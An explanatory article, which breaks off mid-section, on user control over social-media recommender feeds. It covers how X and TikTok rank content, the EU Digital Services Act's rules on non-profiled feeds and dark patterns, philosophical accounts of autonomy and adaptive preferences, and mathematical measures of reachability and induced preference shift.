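# User control over recommender systems: non-personalised feeds, override options and the designs that undermine them

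## How feeds are personalised and what users can change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts on a social network, clips in a video app or products in an online shop. Large platforms hold far more items than anyone could look through, so they have to be selective, and most use software to choose items for each person based on that person's past behaviour. User control, sometimes called "user agency", is a user's ability to decide how this selection works and to change it later. It matters for more than convenience because people's behaviour shapes the feed, and over months the feed may shape what people want from it.

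The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that sets duties for online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's traits, interests or behaviour. How useful this option is depends on how the feed it replaces works.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

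According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the social network X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. X (2026) describes how the feed works from start to finish in its notes to a later version, dated 15 May.

Personalisation begins with gathering candidate posts. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the network for posts that match the user's past interests. A model turns the user's history and each post into separate lists of numbers, multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, and adds up the results. Posts with the highest totals become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted.

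Next comes prediction. For each remaining post, a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern chatbots) estimates the probability of fifteen different actions. Some are things a user does on purpose, such as liking, replying, following the author or pressing "not interested". Others are closer to reflexes, such as clicking, expanding a photo or dwelling on the post. The system then folds these estimates into one number:

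score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The ranking system gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It then adjusts the scores, including by lowering them for authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and fills the feed with the highest-scoring posts.

The weights determine what the system is in effect optimised for. X's notes don't give their values, though Twitter's 2023 release did. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that predicted negative feedback had a high weight in that formula and that platforms change such weights often. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist whose comment appears in Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considered the newer code less transparent than it might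 first appear. Earlier versions showed particular preferences in readable form, whereas a trained model now controls the selection.

The short-video app TikTok works similarly. *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes a first step that retrieves a large number of videos, all of which have already passed moderation. Models then predict, among other things, whether the user will finish, skip, like or share each video and how long they will watch. After ranking, a similarity check replaces videos that are too much alike, for instance because they use the same sound. The feed must also include creators from the user's region, and videos by account holders under 16 are not eligible.

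Both companies use two kinds of evidence to make these predictions. An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of interest or disinterest, such as watch time or skipping. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as choosing a topic or pressing "Not interested". A like is harder to classify, because people often like a post to please its author, without thinking about the ranking. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues contrast TikTok with older networks, where new users began by choosing whom to befriend or follow. TikTok begins by drawing inferences from implicit signals, which gives its users less explicit control. TikTok presents this as a convenience, and in *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2023) it advises people who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

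### What one pause does

Suppose a new user opens TikTok and chooses no topics. The app starts such users on a general feed of popular videos. She flicks past a dance and a recipe, then stops for ten seconds on a clip of someone restoring a rusty knife. Although she presses nothing, the app records a watch time well above her average.

At the next request, the system must choose between a football clip and another restoration clip. The figures below are invented, and a real system uses many more predictions but combines them in the same way. Finishing a video has a weight of 1 and liking it a weight of 2. The last two columns show each clip's score under a heavy and a light penalty for a predicted "Not interested".

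| Clip | Finish | Like | "Not interested" | Score, penalty −10 | Score, penalty −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Restoration, before the pause | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Restoration, after the pause | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Restoration, after she presses "Not interested" | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

Before she pauses, the system ranks football highest. Afterwards, it ranks restoration highest and shows her a second knife clip, perhaps followed by one about a clock. If she watches those too, the estimates for restoration rise again. Meanwhile, she produces no new evidence about football because she can't finish or skip clips she isn't shown. Her behaviour changes the system's predictions, which change what she sees and so limit the behaviour it can record next. Most worries about personalisation centre on this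 feedback loop.

The loop can start from a misreading, since she may have stopped because the knife looked dangerous or because the doorbell rang. TikTok says that it generally avoids showing two videos in a row with the same sound or creator, and that it deliberately mixes in videos unrelated to a user's expressed interests. These measures limit the loop, but the company controls them and users cannot strengthen them.

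In the bottom row of the table, the user has pressed the same button in both systems. The heavy penalty pushes restoration clips out of sight, but the light one leaves them just ahead of football, 0.40 to 0.39. An outsider looking at the screen could not tell which system was which.

### Four kinds of control

Users can intervene at different points in this chain, and the point matters more than the label on the button.

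Feedback on single items is the most familiar kind of control. A TikTok user can press and hold on a video and choose "Not interested". The company says it will then limit how much of that type of content it recommends. On X, choosing "Not interested" gives the model an example of what the user rejects. In both cases the user adds evidence to a prediction rather than giving an instruction. Researchers have had to test from outside the companies whether such buttons work.

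Settings apply to the whole feed at once, but they vary in how strictly they work. A keyword filter acts as a rule. X, for example, removes posts containing a muted word before any scoring takes place. TikTok (2025) extended its keyword filters with an AI feature that also limits content with similar words, such as synonyms, and shows the user which words it has added. Topic settings are looser. The trade news site Social Media Today reported on TikTok's "Manage Topics", a set of sliders that let users indicate how much they want to see of more than ten broad subjects. Reviglio and Fabbri explain in *Navigating the Digital Services Act* that Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, goes further by displaying the interests it has inferred as tags, down to "traditional snacks", and letting users remove a tag or change its weight. A reset, which TikTok calls a refresh, is meant to let the user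 start again with new content.

When a user switches to a non-profiled feed, the platform still ranks items, but by date, general popularity or some other measure that does not require an estimate of that user's interests. Someone who wants to see less about knives and more about football must give up the whole personalised selection to get rid of one bad inference. Reviglio and Fabbri therefore propose letting users set what share of their feed is personalised.

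Finally, a user can replace the platform's ranking with someone else's. Middleware is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user, such as a browser extension that reorders posts after the page has loaded. This is the only one of the four options that takes the choice of weights away from the platform, but middleware can still only sort the posts the platform sends it.

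### Why a non-profiled feed is not an unfiltered one

No large platform has a setting for "turning the algorithm off", although people often speak of doing this. The DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) defines a recommender system broadly enough to cover any automated system that determines "the relative order or prominence of information displayed". Under this definition, software that only sorts by date is also a recommender system.

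A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Its main filter is the user's list of follows, so a person who follows nobody sees an empty feed. Moderators and spam filters also screen the posts. Sorting by date favours accounts that post often. An account that posts thirty times a day takes up thirty places, while a friend's weekly post may be pushed too far down to notice before the user next opens the app.

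TikTok's main feed was never based on follows, so it could not simply become chronological. The European "Popular feed", which TikTok (2023) introduced on 28 August, replaces personal recommendations with videos popular locally and globally. According to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today, search without personalisation returns popular results from the user's region in their preferred language, while the Following and Friends feeds show posts from accounts the user follows, in chronological order.

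Two people in the same town may get much the same popular feed, but location, language and moderation have all narrowed what it shows. If the popularity counts include views from personalised feeds, other people's profiles also influence what the unprofiled user sees. The option still has some value, but these influences limit what can be inferred about it from other feeds. An experiment comparing a personalised feed with a chronological one measures the effect of one rule against another, so its result may not apply to a feed of popular videos.

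### What Articles 25, 27 and 38 require

The DSA imposes duties in layers, depending on the type of service and increasing with its size (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *The EU Digital Services Act*). It applies to services offered in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Articles 25 and 27 bind online platforms, which store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. Micro and small enterprises, with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover, are exempt. A streaming service that offers only films it has licensed itself is not an online platform, even if it personalises heavily. Article 38 binds only very large online platforms, which the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

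Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, a term used only in the preamble. Platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices, and the article lists three: giving some choices more prominence than others, asking again after the user has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Recital 67 in the preamble adds default settings that are very difficult to change.

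Article 25(2) narrows the prohibition considerably by excluding practices covered by two older laws, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both apply to much of interface design. The directive covers misleading sales countdowns, for example, and the GDPR covers consent boxes that steer people towards sharing their data. A confusing switch for profiling might plausibly fall under either the prohibition or the GDPR, since it concerns both interface design and the use of personal data.

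Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to modify them. This includes the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several options for ordering information, it must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, through a function "directly and easily accessible" from the section where the information is ranked. Reviglio and Fabbri note that a smaller platform with a single ranking has no duty to create a second, and they doubt that many will voluntarily take on the extra burden.

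Article 38 requires the largest platforms to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling as the GDPR defines it. One app may therefore need several such options, because its main feed, short videos and comments may use separate systems. The article does not require the non-profiled option to be the default, set any standard for its quality, or require platforms to stop recording what people watch while it is on. None of the three articles requires a platform to allow an outside ranker.

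### Questions an assessment must answer

A platform can satisfy much of this wording and still give its users little control. Judging whether users are in control means answering six questions, which together require more than one kind of evidence.

1. Does an option exist? Researchers can answer this by inspecting the interface and the platform's published terms. Whether an existing option is also the one that the law demands is for regulators and courts.

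2. Can users find it? An inspection can count the steps from the feed to the switch and record how the screens word the choice. Only surveys and usage figures show whether ordinary people get there. A low usage figure is hard to interpret, since it could mean that people prefer the personalised feed or that they have never heard of the alternative.

3. Does it persist? Persistence means that a choice stays in force across sessions and across sections of an app, so an inspector has to close the app, reopen it, move around and look again. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, describes what he identifies as the first court case on these provisions, which a Dutch digital rights group brought against Meta, complaining among other things that Facebook and Instagram reverted to the profiled feed by themselves.

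4. Does it keep the service usable? An option that ruins the app offers a choice only on paper. Field experiments, in which real users live with a different feed for weeks, give the best evidence on what they lose and gain. Trials of newly designed controls can show whether the loss is avoidable.

5. Does it change what users see? Here researchers mostly rely on simulated accounts, which they run themselves, often by software. Two accounts behave identically except that one presses the button, and the difference between their feeds measures its effect. Mathematical models address a related matter called reachability: whether any sequence of actions open to a user would get the system to recommend a given item.

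6. Can it undo earlier influence? This has a technical half and a human half. Simulated accounts can show whether recommendations return to their starting point after a reset. They cannot show whether a person does, because a simulated account has no tastes of its own to alter. If months of restoration clips have made someone want restoration clips, a reset feed will soon fill with them again, and rightly so by its own logic. Detecting such a preference shift takes experiments that follow people over time. Deciding whether the new preference is any less theirs than the old one takes philosophical argument.

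## What it means to control how one's preferences form

Suppose Ruth joins a video app for its cooking clips and has no interest in exercise. One evening she pauses on a workout video, and the feed starts showing her more of them. Six months later, fitness videos make up about half of what she sees. She looks forward to them, and when a friend asks, she says she likes them. If she had paused on a pottery clip that evening instead, she might now be telling her friend that she likes pottery.

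The fact that an app gave someone a taste doesn't by itself show that the taste isn't hers, because nearly every taste comes from outside the person who has it. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, begins by granting that nobody is "self-made" and that influences throughout a person's life explain what she values. If an outside cause were enough to make a preference not her own, nobody would own any preferences. Philosophers treat the problem as one of personal autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates from Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy can concern any part of life, including what someone watches. Theories of it disagree about which influences leave a person autonomous.

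### Endorsing a desire

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for the answer in the structure of a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a workout. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want cigarettes. It is a second-order volition when the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them, but has no wish to act on it.

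Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The first hates his addiction and fights it, but always loses. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. The third, the willing addict, is delighted with his addiction and would renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would act on the craving even if he wanted not to, but that he still takes the drug freely.

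Ruth could resemble any of them. When she says "I like them", she reports a first-order desire, but not whether she is glad to be someone who spends her evenings this way. If she is, the preference is hers on Frankfurt's account, wherever it came from. He accepts this consequence. In a footnote, he imagines that another person has deliberately made the willing addict an addict. The addict and that person may then both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. By the same reasoning, Ruth's taste could be her own and the platform could still be responsible for it.

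The willing addict also shows why an exit matters to people who will never use it. For Ruth's will to be free, she must be able to stop watching if she ever wants to, and being happy with the feed doesn't show that she can.

The obvious weakness of endorsement is that someone might tamper with it. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, agreed that an autonomous person identifies with the influences that motivate her, but added that this identification must come about in the right way. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) quotes his fuller statement of this condition, which requires distinguishing influences that subvert people's critical faculties, such as hypnotic suggestion, from those that improve them. Dworkin admitted that he had no general rule for telling them apart.

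Colburn also retells a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that shows why the condition is needed. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her reluctance seems more her own than the higher-order wish to be rid of it. Ruth could be in a similar position if the videos have also taught her that people who skip a day are weak. Her approval of her new habit would then come from the same source as the habit, so it could hardly show that the habit is her own.

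### How the desire arose

Christman objects that a manipulator could produce inner harmony as well as single desires. Severe enough conditioning might leave someone with a coherent set of wants, or even a coherent life, all of it someone else's work. He therefore judges a desire by its history. Ruth is autonomous with respect to her liking for fitness videos on three conditions:

- She did not resist the way the liking developed when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
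- Her lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, regards this historical component as Christman's crucial advance on Frankfurt and Dworkin. It is also much harder to apply. Ruth paid no attention to the process, so we have to ask what she would have done if she had. If the app had shown her a chart in the third week of fitness videos taking over her feed, with a note that the climb began with one pause, she might have shrugged or been alarmed. Asking her today is a poor substitute, because the process has already shaped the person who answers.

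The self-reflection condition is no easier. Videos that autoplay at one in the morning leave little time for thought, but it is unclear whether they inhibit reflection or merely fail to encourage it. Christman's later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* takes up the worry that such requirements presuppose more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A platform has an unusual advantage over parents and schools here, because its logs record much of the history that Ruth would need to see.

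### Preferences that fit the menu

In a fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, uses the story to criticise utilitarianism, which measures how well people fare by whether they get what they want. By that measure the fox loses nothing, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

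Ruth's case fits the fable imperfectly. She could always have found other videos by typing "cooking" into the search box. The main change was that she came to value something on offer, whereas adaptation, in Elster's view as Colburn reports it, usually means devaluing something that isn't. Her lost interest in cooking fits better if she lost it because the clips stopped coming and she assumed there was nothing good left, an effect a feed can have even when the platform removes no videos.

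Elster's argument has more force against the platform's defence of itself. If the company cites Ruth's watch time, or a survey in which she gave her feed five stars, it is relying on preferences that the feed helped to create. Her satisfaction therefore can't show that the feed hasn't harmed her, although the feed's influence on her preferences doesn't prove that it has.

People also adapt their preferences on purpose. Colburn gives the example of someone who is always hungry and cultivates a taste for cheap food. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it compatible with autonomy, but Colburn is not satisfied with how Elster distinguishes it from sour grapes. For instance, the flaw in adaptive preferences can't be that they form unconsciously, because nobody consciously produces a desire for sleep either. Colburn's test is whether the influence is covert, meaning that it explains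 the preference only while the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They may still want it after learning of the trick, but they then need another reason, such as liking ice cream.

If Ruth learned how her taste arose, she might say that the videos had taught her to lift things without hurting her back. That reason would still hold up once she knew it. Even a taste formed by repetition alone may survive such knowledge, since people know that hearing a song repeatedly can make them like it, and they come to like it anyway.

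### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as one party's use of information technology to covertly influence another's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A manipulated person doesn't know what is happening, unlike someone who is persuaded with reasons or coerced by the removal of acceptable options. Under this definition, an influence can be open even if people don't understand every psychological mechanism at work on them. It is enough, for example, that a smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet knows roughly why it is there.

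Ruth knows roughly that the app shows her more of what she watches, so on the ordinary version of her story nobody manipulated her, however strong the pull. It would be different if the company had worked out that she is easiest to hook when she feels bad about her body, and had saved the most dramatic weight-loss clips for those evenings. This is plausible. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a leaked Facebook strategy document, which the three authors also discuss, about detecting from posts and pictures when young people felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied targeting them on that basis.

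Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition leaves a gap for recommender systems, because it counts influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. A model trained to predict watch time might produce the same cruel timing without anyone at the company having thought of it. Susser and colleagues also describe a broader category of manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. That would arguably cover a company that discovers what its model is doing and leaves it running.

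### Authenticity and self-knowledge

Brown builds on Frankfurt's distinction by treating authenticity as having at least two parts: acting on desires that one reflectively endorses, which he calls volitional alignment, and understanding what those desires are. He argues that feeds damage alignment by design because they learn from behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people want to want. Someone can pause on a clip by accident, but can also watch an eye-catching one while thinking such clips a waste of time.

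Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do. The finding is about time, though, and doesn't show whether they would disown a particular taste such as Ruth's.

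Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man long married to a woman, who notices how much LGBTQ+ content he sees and begins to think about a side of himself he had lost sight of. The BBC journalist Ellie House described a similar experience, realising that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines. The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people stop making up their own minds when they defer to an algorithm about what they feel. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't defer, because they answered for themselves the question that the recommendations prompted.

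Users may guess wrongly why a system shows them certain content. Another of Brown's characters, a progressive Muslim named Farah, keeps seeing content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that her own behaviour must resemble theirs and limits contact with her relatives. The system may have used only her neighbourhood to select the content.

The feed may have discovered something about Ruth, but she had no earlier interest in exercise, whereas Hao knew he was attracted to men before he noticed anything about his feed. The viewing history that now marks Ruth as a fitness fan consists largely of videos the system chose, so the feed reflects her tastes less accurately than it appears to. Her interest in fitness could still be authentic, since Brown allows that people construct some of their desires.

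### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | What decides the matter | Ruth's taste as described | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants this desire to move her | Hers, if she is glad of it | She wishes she watched less |
| Dworkin | Whether she endorses it with her critical faculties intact | Probably hers | The feed also gave her the standards she judges by |
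| Christman | Whether she would have resisted the process had she attended to it | Unsettled | Good evidence of how she would have reacted |
| Elster | Whether she fitted her wants to what seemed available | Perhaps partly adaptive | She tries other things and still prefers fitness |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Whether someone steered her covertly | No manipulation | The company timed clips to her low moments |
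| Brown | Whether she endorses the desire and understands it | Possibly endorsed, poorly understood | She learns why the system chose these videos |

Frankfurt's theory concerns whether a desire is the user's own, while Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation concerns how the company treated her, so their verdicts can differ without contradiction. The difference is sharpest if the company did time the clips to Ruth's worst evenings and she is now wholeheartedly glad of the result. The taste is then fully hers, but the company manipulated her. If instead everything happened in the open and she can't stop although she longs to, nobody has manipulated her, but she is in the position of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A user's contentment or regret is therefore not enough to establish whether a platform manipulated her.

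### If no feed is neutral

Items at the top of a feed get more attention, and users come to like some of them as a result. Feeds ordered by date or popularity also favour some items over others, so either would have given Ruth tastes she hadn't planned. If every feed shapes its users' preferences, that alone is not a reason to single out the personalised one.

This isn't a serious problem for these accounts, because they distinguish between kinds of influence rather than requiring preferences to be uninfluenced. A library's shelving also shapes what its readers come to like, but the librarian doesn't track how long each reader hesitates or rearrange the shelves for her overnight. An arrangement that adapts to one person's weak moments, in ways she can't see, is open to objections that don't apply to a fixed and visible one.

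No feed can show what a user would have liked if left alone, because every alternative would have influenced her too. Anyone who claims that a recommender changed her preferences therefore has to say what the comparison is, and formal definitions of preference shift have to include that baseline. A non-profiled feed is valuable because it gives her another influence to choose, not because it returns her to her real self.

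### Choosing to let someone else choose

People often let others choose for them, such as newspaper editors or a friend who always picks the restaurant. Ruth may do the same because she has better things to do than manage a feed. Christman gives the argument its most general form, writing in a footnote that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed in that way. Colburn adds the case of someone who has tried and failed to change her own tastes, and who knowingly submits to an expert in covert persuasion whose methods are hidden from her.

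It would be hard to reject delegation outright without condemning much of ordinary life. The better reply is that a person has to choose to delegate. Colburn's character knows what she is handing over and why, whereas Ruth installed an app to watch people cook and got the personalised feed by default. The defence would be much stronger if Ruth had looked at the alternatives and gone back to that feed.

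Brown quotes research by Stray and colleagues which found that many users see no value in the controls that platforms give them. These users may be choosing to let the platform decide for them, or they may equally find the controls inadequate. Brown points out that the finding covers only the controls that platforms now provide, such as "See fewer posts like this".

Delegation also has to be revocable, which is harder to ensure with a recommender. A client can dismiss a bad financial adviser because the adviser has not changed her idea of what money is for. A feed that changes what Ruth enjoys may also change how she judges the feed. A single decision to delegate, made years ago, therefore justifies the feed's influence less as her tastes move further from those she had then.

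### Protecting people from what they like

Ruth is an adult who says she likes fitness videos. A regulator or philosopher who tells her that this preference doesn't count seems to be treating her like a child. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, distinguishes procedural theories, which accept any values the person came to hold on her own, from theories on which autonomy also requires a capacity to correct one's values by objective standards. On the second kind of theory, values clearly harmful to a person's own fulfilment may be a sign that she lacks that capacity. These theories are more open to the charge of paternalism because they let outsiders judge what she wants. Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman don't ask whether fitness is a worthwhile interest. Christman explicitly rejects an external standard of rationality, arguing that it would separate autonomy from the judgements of real people.

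Even a procedural theory can become overbearing. An official can conveniently claim that Ruth would have resisted had she known, and she can't easily disprove it. Adapted preferences may also carry moral weight. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators are willing to dismiss that weight altogether. Whatever produced Ruth's interest in fitness, taking the videos away now would frustrate a want she actually has.

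The most convincing answer is to direct the rules at the platform. If a law forbids a company to exploit users' insecurity, Ruth can still search for workouts and watch any video she likes. Telling her how her feed developed, or giving her a switch, restricts her even less. A rule that capped the number of fitness videos she could watch would be paternalistic, but none of these theories supports such a rule.

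### What each account would require of a platform

On Frankfurt's and Dworkin's views, users need chances to reflect and a way out. An app could ask Ruth now and then whether she is glad to be watching so much fitness, and give her answer more weight than her watch time. Brown discusses such surveys and cautions that their effect depends on whether people answer and how far the company lets the answers override engagement. The way out has to be easy to use at the moment of temptation, because a user may be like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who already wants to stop but takes the drug anyway.

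Christman's theory requires disclosure specific to each user. Ruth would need to see how her own feed was changing, and what had set off the change, while she could still resist it. A general description of the ranking system would not give her this information.

A platform would have to keep showing users other options to guard against the adaptation Elster describes, so that cooking did not disappear from Ruth's feed merely because she had paused on other content. It would also need better evidence of its merits than the satisfaction of users whose preferences it had shaped.

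Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account supports a limit that applies whatever the user chooses. Users would not learn from a line about "personalised content" in the terms of service that a clip was timed to a bad evening. They would need a notice such as "we are showing you this because you seem low", which would probably ruin the effect. A company that wants the effect has every reason to omit the notice, so the practical remedy is a ban on exploiting such moments, including for users who are pleased with the outcome.

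Brown wants recommenders that users can both steer and understand. "People like you watched this" is useless to Ruth unless she learns whether "like you" refers to her viewing or her postcode. He concedes, though, that the technical means to explain the most sophisticated systems do not yet exist. He also sees a tension between his two aims. If House had specified everything she wanted to hear, she might never have come across the playlists that made her think. He suggests that controls should show a user how the system has grouped her and then ask whether she wants more of the same.

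The DSA's rules on non-profiled feeds and ranking parameters cover part of this list, but they don't require a platform to show Ruth how fitness came to fill half her feed, or to ask her whether she is glad it did.

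## Mathematical measures of user control

Ruth, whose cooking feed turned into a fitness feed, may want to know whether she can bring the cooking back by doing anything in the app. If the recommender is simple enough, researchers can work this out with a few lines of algebra. They have also tried to calculate how far a new ranking system would shift people's tastes, when longer sessions leave people worse off, and how much a feed differs from what its reader signed up for. Most of the arithmetic is simple, so the results depend heavily on the assumptions behind it.

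### Which items a user can reach

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) studies reachability in systems that learn from ratings. In these systems, a user acts by changing her ratings in the ways the interface allows. One app may let her revise old ratings, while another only lets her react to the next few suggestions. The paper defines a user's "recourse" as the percentage of unseen items that she can reach, and a system's "availability" as the percentage of all items that at least one possible user can reach.

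Their analysis covers models that give each user and each item a short list of numbers, called a vector. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, the same multiply-and-add step that X uses to gather posts from outside a user's network. Take four films:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.4, 0.4), D = (−1, −1)

For a user with the vector (x, y), film A scores x, B scores y, C scores 0.4x + 0.4y and D scores −x − y. The system recommends the film with the highest score. Roughly, A is pure action, B is pure romance, C is a mild mix of both, and D suits people who dislike both.

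A user who likes action and romance equally, with the vector (1, 1), looks like the ideal audience for C. But C scores 0.8 with her, and A and B score 1 each. No other user would do better, because C is a weighted average of the other three films:

C = 7/15 A + 7/15 B + 1/15 D

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so C lies inside the convex hull of the other films, here the triangle with A, B and D at its corners. C's score is therefore always the same weighted average of the other three scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. It could equal the largest only if A, B and D all had the same score, which requires x = y = −x − y and therefore x = y = 0. For every non-zero vector, some other film scores higher than C.

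Dean and colleagues prove the general rule that when a system recommends one item at a time, the available items are the corners of the hull. Longer lists can also include items that are not corners. For a user at (1, 0), A scores 1 and C scores 0.4, ahead of B and D, so a feed with two places would show her both A and C.

An exact calculation soon requires too much computation as lists get longer, so the researchers used a quicker test that can miss some reachable items. They applied it to 10,681 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For people who had seen fewer than 100 films, only about 60% of the films passed the test with vectors of 16 numbers, compared with about 99% with 256 or 512 numbers. The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the rest, so a feedback loop could keep them from being recommended.

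### Users who can change only a few ratings

In this model, a user can't choose her vector freely. Her fixed ratings set its starting point, and the ratings she can change move it only in certain directions. Suppose a user starts at (0.5, 0), and the one rating she can change moves both numbers by the same amount, so that her vector is (0.5 + s, s). A scores 0.5 + s and B scores s. B always scores 0.5 less than A, so she can't reach B, although other users can. She can reach D by pushing s below −1/3. If the rating scale keeps s from going below −0.3, she can't reach D either, and A is the only film the system will ever recommend to her.

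A user has full reach, meaning access to every available item, if she can set at least as many ratings as there are numbers in her vector and the rated items differ enough from one another. The proof assumes that ratings can take any value, which is not true of a five-star scale. Larger models therefore make more items available in principle, but users need more extensive controls to reach them. In a test with 100 MovieLens users and the 1,000 most-rated films, larger models gave more reach to people who could edit a long history, while smaller models gave more to people who could only react to five new suggestions. Five random films gave slightly more reach than the five with the highest predicted ratings. Ruth has a similar problem if the app lets her respond only to a run of near-identical fitness clips.

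Many recommenders include an element of chance. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replace the yes-or-no definition with the highest probability that any permitted action can achieve:

ρ*(u, i) = maximum over permitted actions a of P(system recommends i to u after a)

In their model, an item's probability is proportional to e^(β × score), and a larger β makes the system favour the highest-scoring item more strongly. This randomness gives film C some chance of appearing but gives the user little control over it. Even if she could choose any vector, she could raise C's chance to only about 29%, compared with 25% if the system ignored her vector and picked at random. For A, she could get as close to 100% as she wished.

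Curmei and colleagues prove that, for this kind of model, a company can make everything reachable without making its predictions worse. The company adds a third number to each film's vector, chosen so that all the film vectors have the same length, and adds a 0 to each user's vector. The predictions stay the same because the films' new numbers are multiplied by zero. A is now (1, 0, 1), B is (0, 1, 1), C is about (0.4, 0.4, 1.3) and D is (−1, −1, 0). If a user's later ratings move her vector to (0, 0, 1), C comes first with a score of 1.3. She needs control of at least three ratings to move her vector freely.

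Their tests on real rating data also measure how far users could reduce a system's bias towards well-rated films. In one film model, which predicts ratings from similar films, users could barely reduce it. The correlation between a film's average rating and its availability was 0.95 by default and 0.94 when users acted as cleverly as possible. In a model based on vectors, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57.

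To calculate any of these measures, an outside auditor needs the item vectors, the rule that updates each user's representation, the rule that selects items and a list of the actions the interface permits. Without them, the auditor can try many rating histories and record what appears, which can prove that an item is reachable but not that it is unreachable.

Reachability also assumes a perfectly strategic user who knows how the model works. If Ruth could get cooking back only by giving forty carefully chosen ratings, the basic measure would still count cooking as reachable. Dean and colleagues allow for the effort involved, but warn that if the way they model it doesn't match real behaviour, the analysis "may lend an appearance of fairness without substance". The results cover a single round of interaction, and the hull theorem doesn't extend to a transformer such as the one that ranks posts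 on X.

### How far a system moves preferences

A user will not try to reach cooking clips if the feed has shifted her preferences towards fitness. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies should estimate such shifts before they deploy a new system, because a system trained to maximise long-term engagement can increase it by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

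The method again treats preferences as a vector and an item's value to a user as a dot product. Nobody can observe the vector, so the researchers assume that the higher an item's value, the more likely the user is to choose it. They then train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose. The network estimates each person's next preferences, this assumption is used to turn them into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices.

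The researchers forecast the effects of a new system by having it pick a list of items, simulating the user's choice, adding both to her history and repeating the process. Many such runs show how a population's tastes would probably change.

The forecast doesn't show whether the movement is bad. For that, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust, and measure the departure from them:

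departure = sum over time of the expected value of (item · actual preferences − item · safe preferences)

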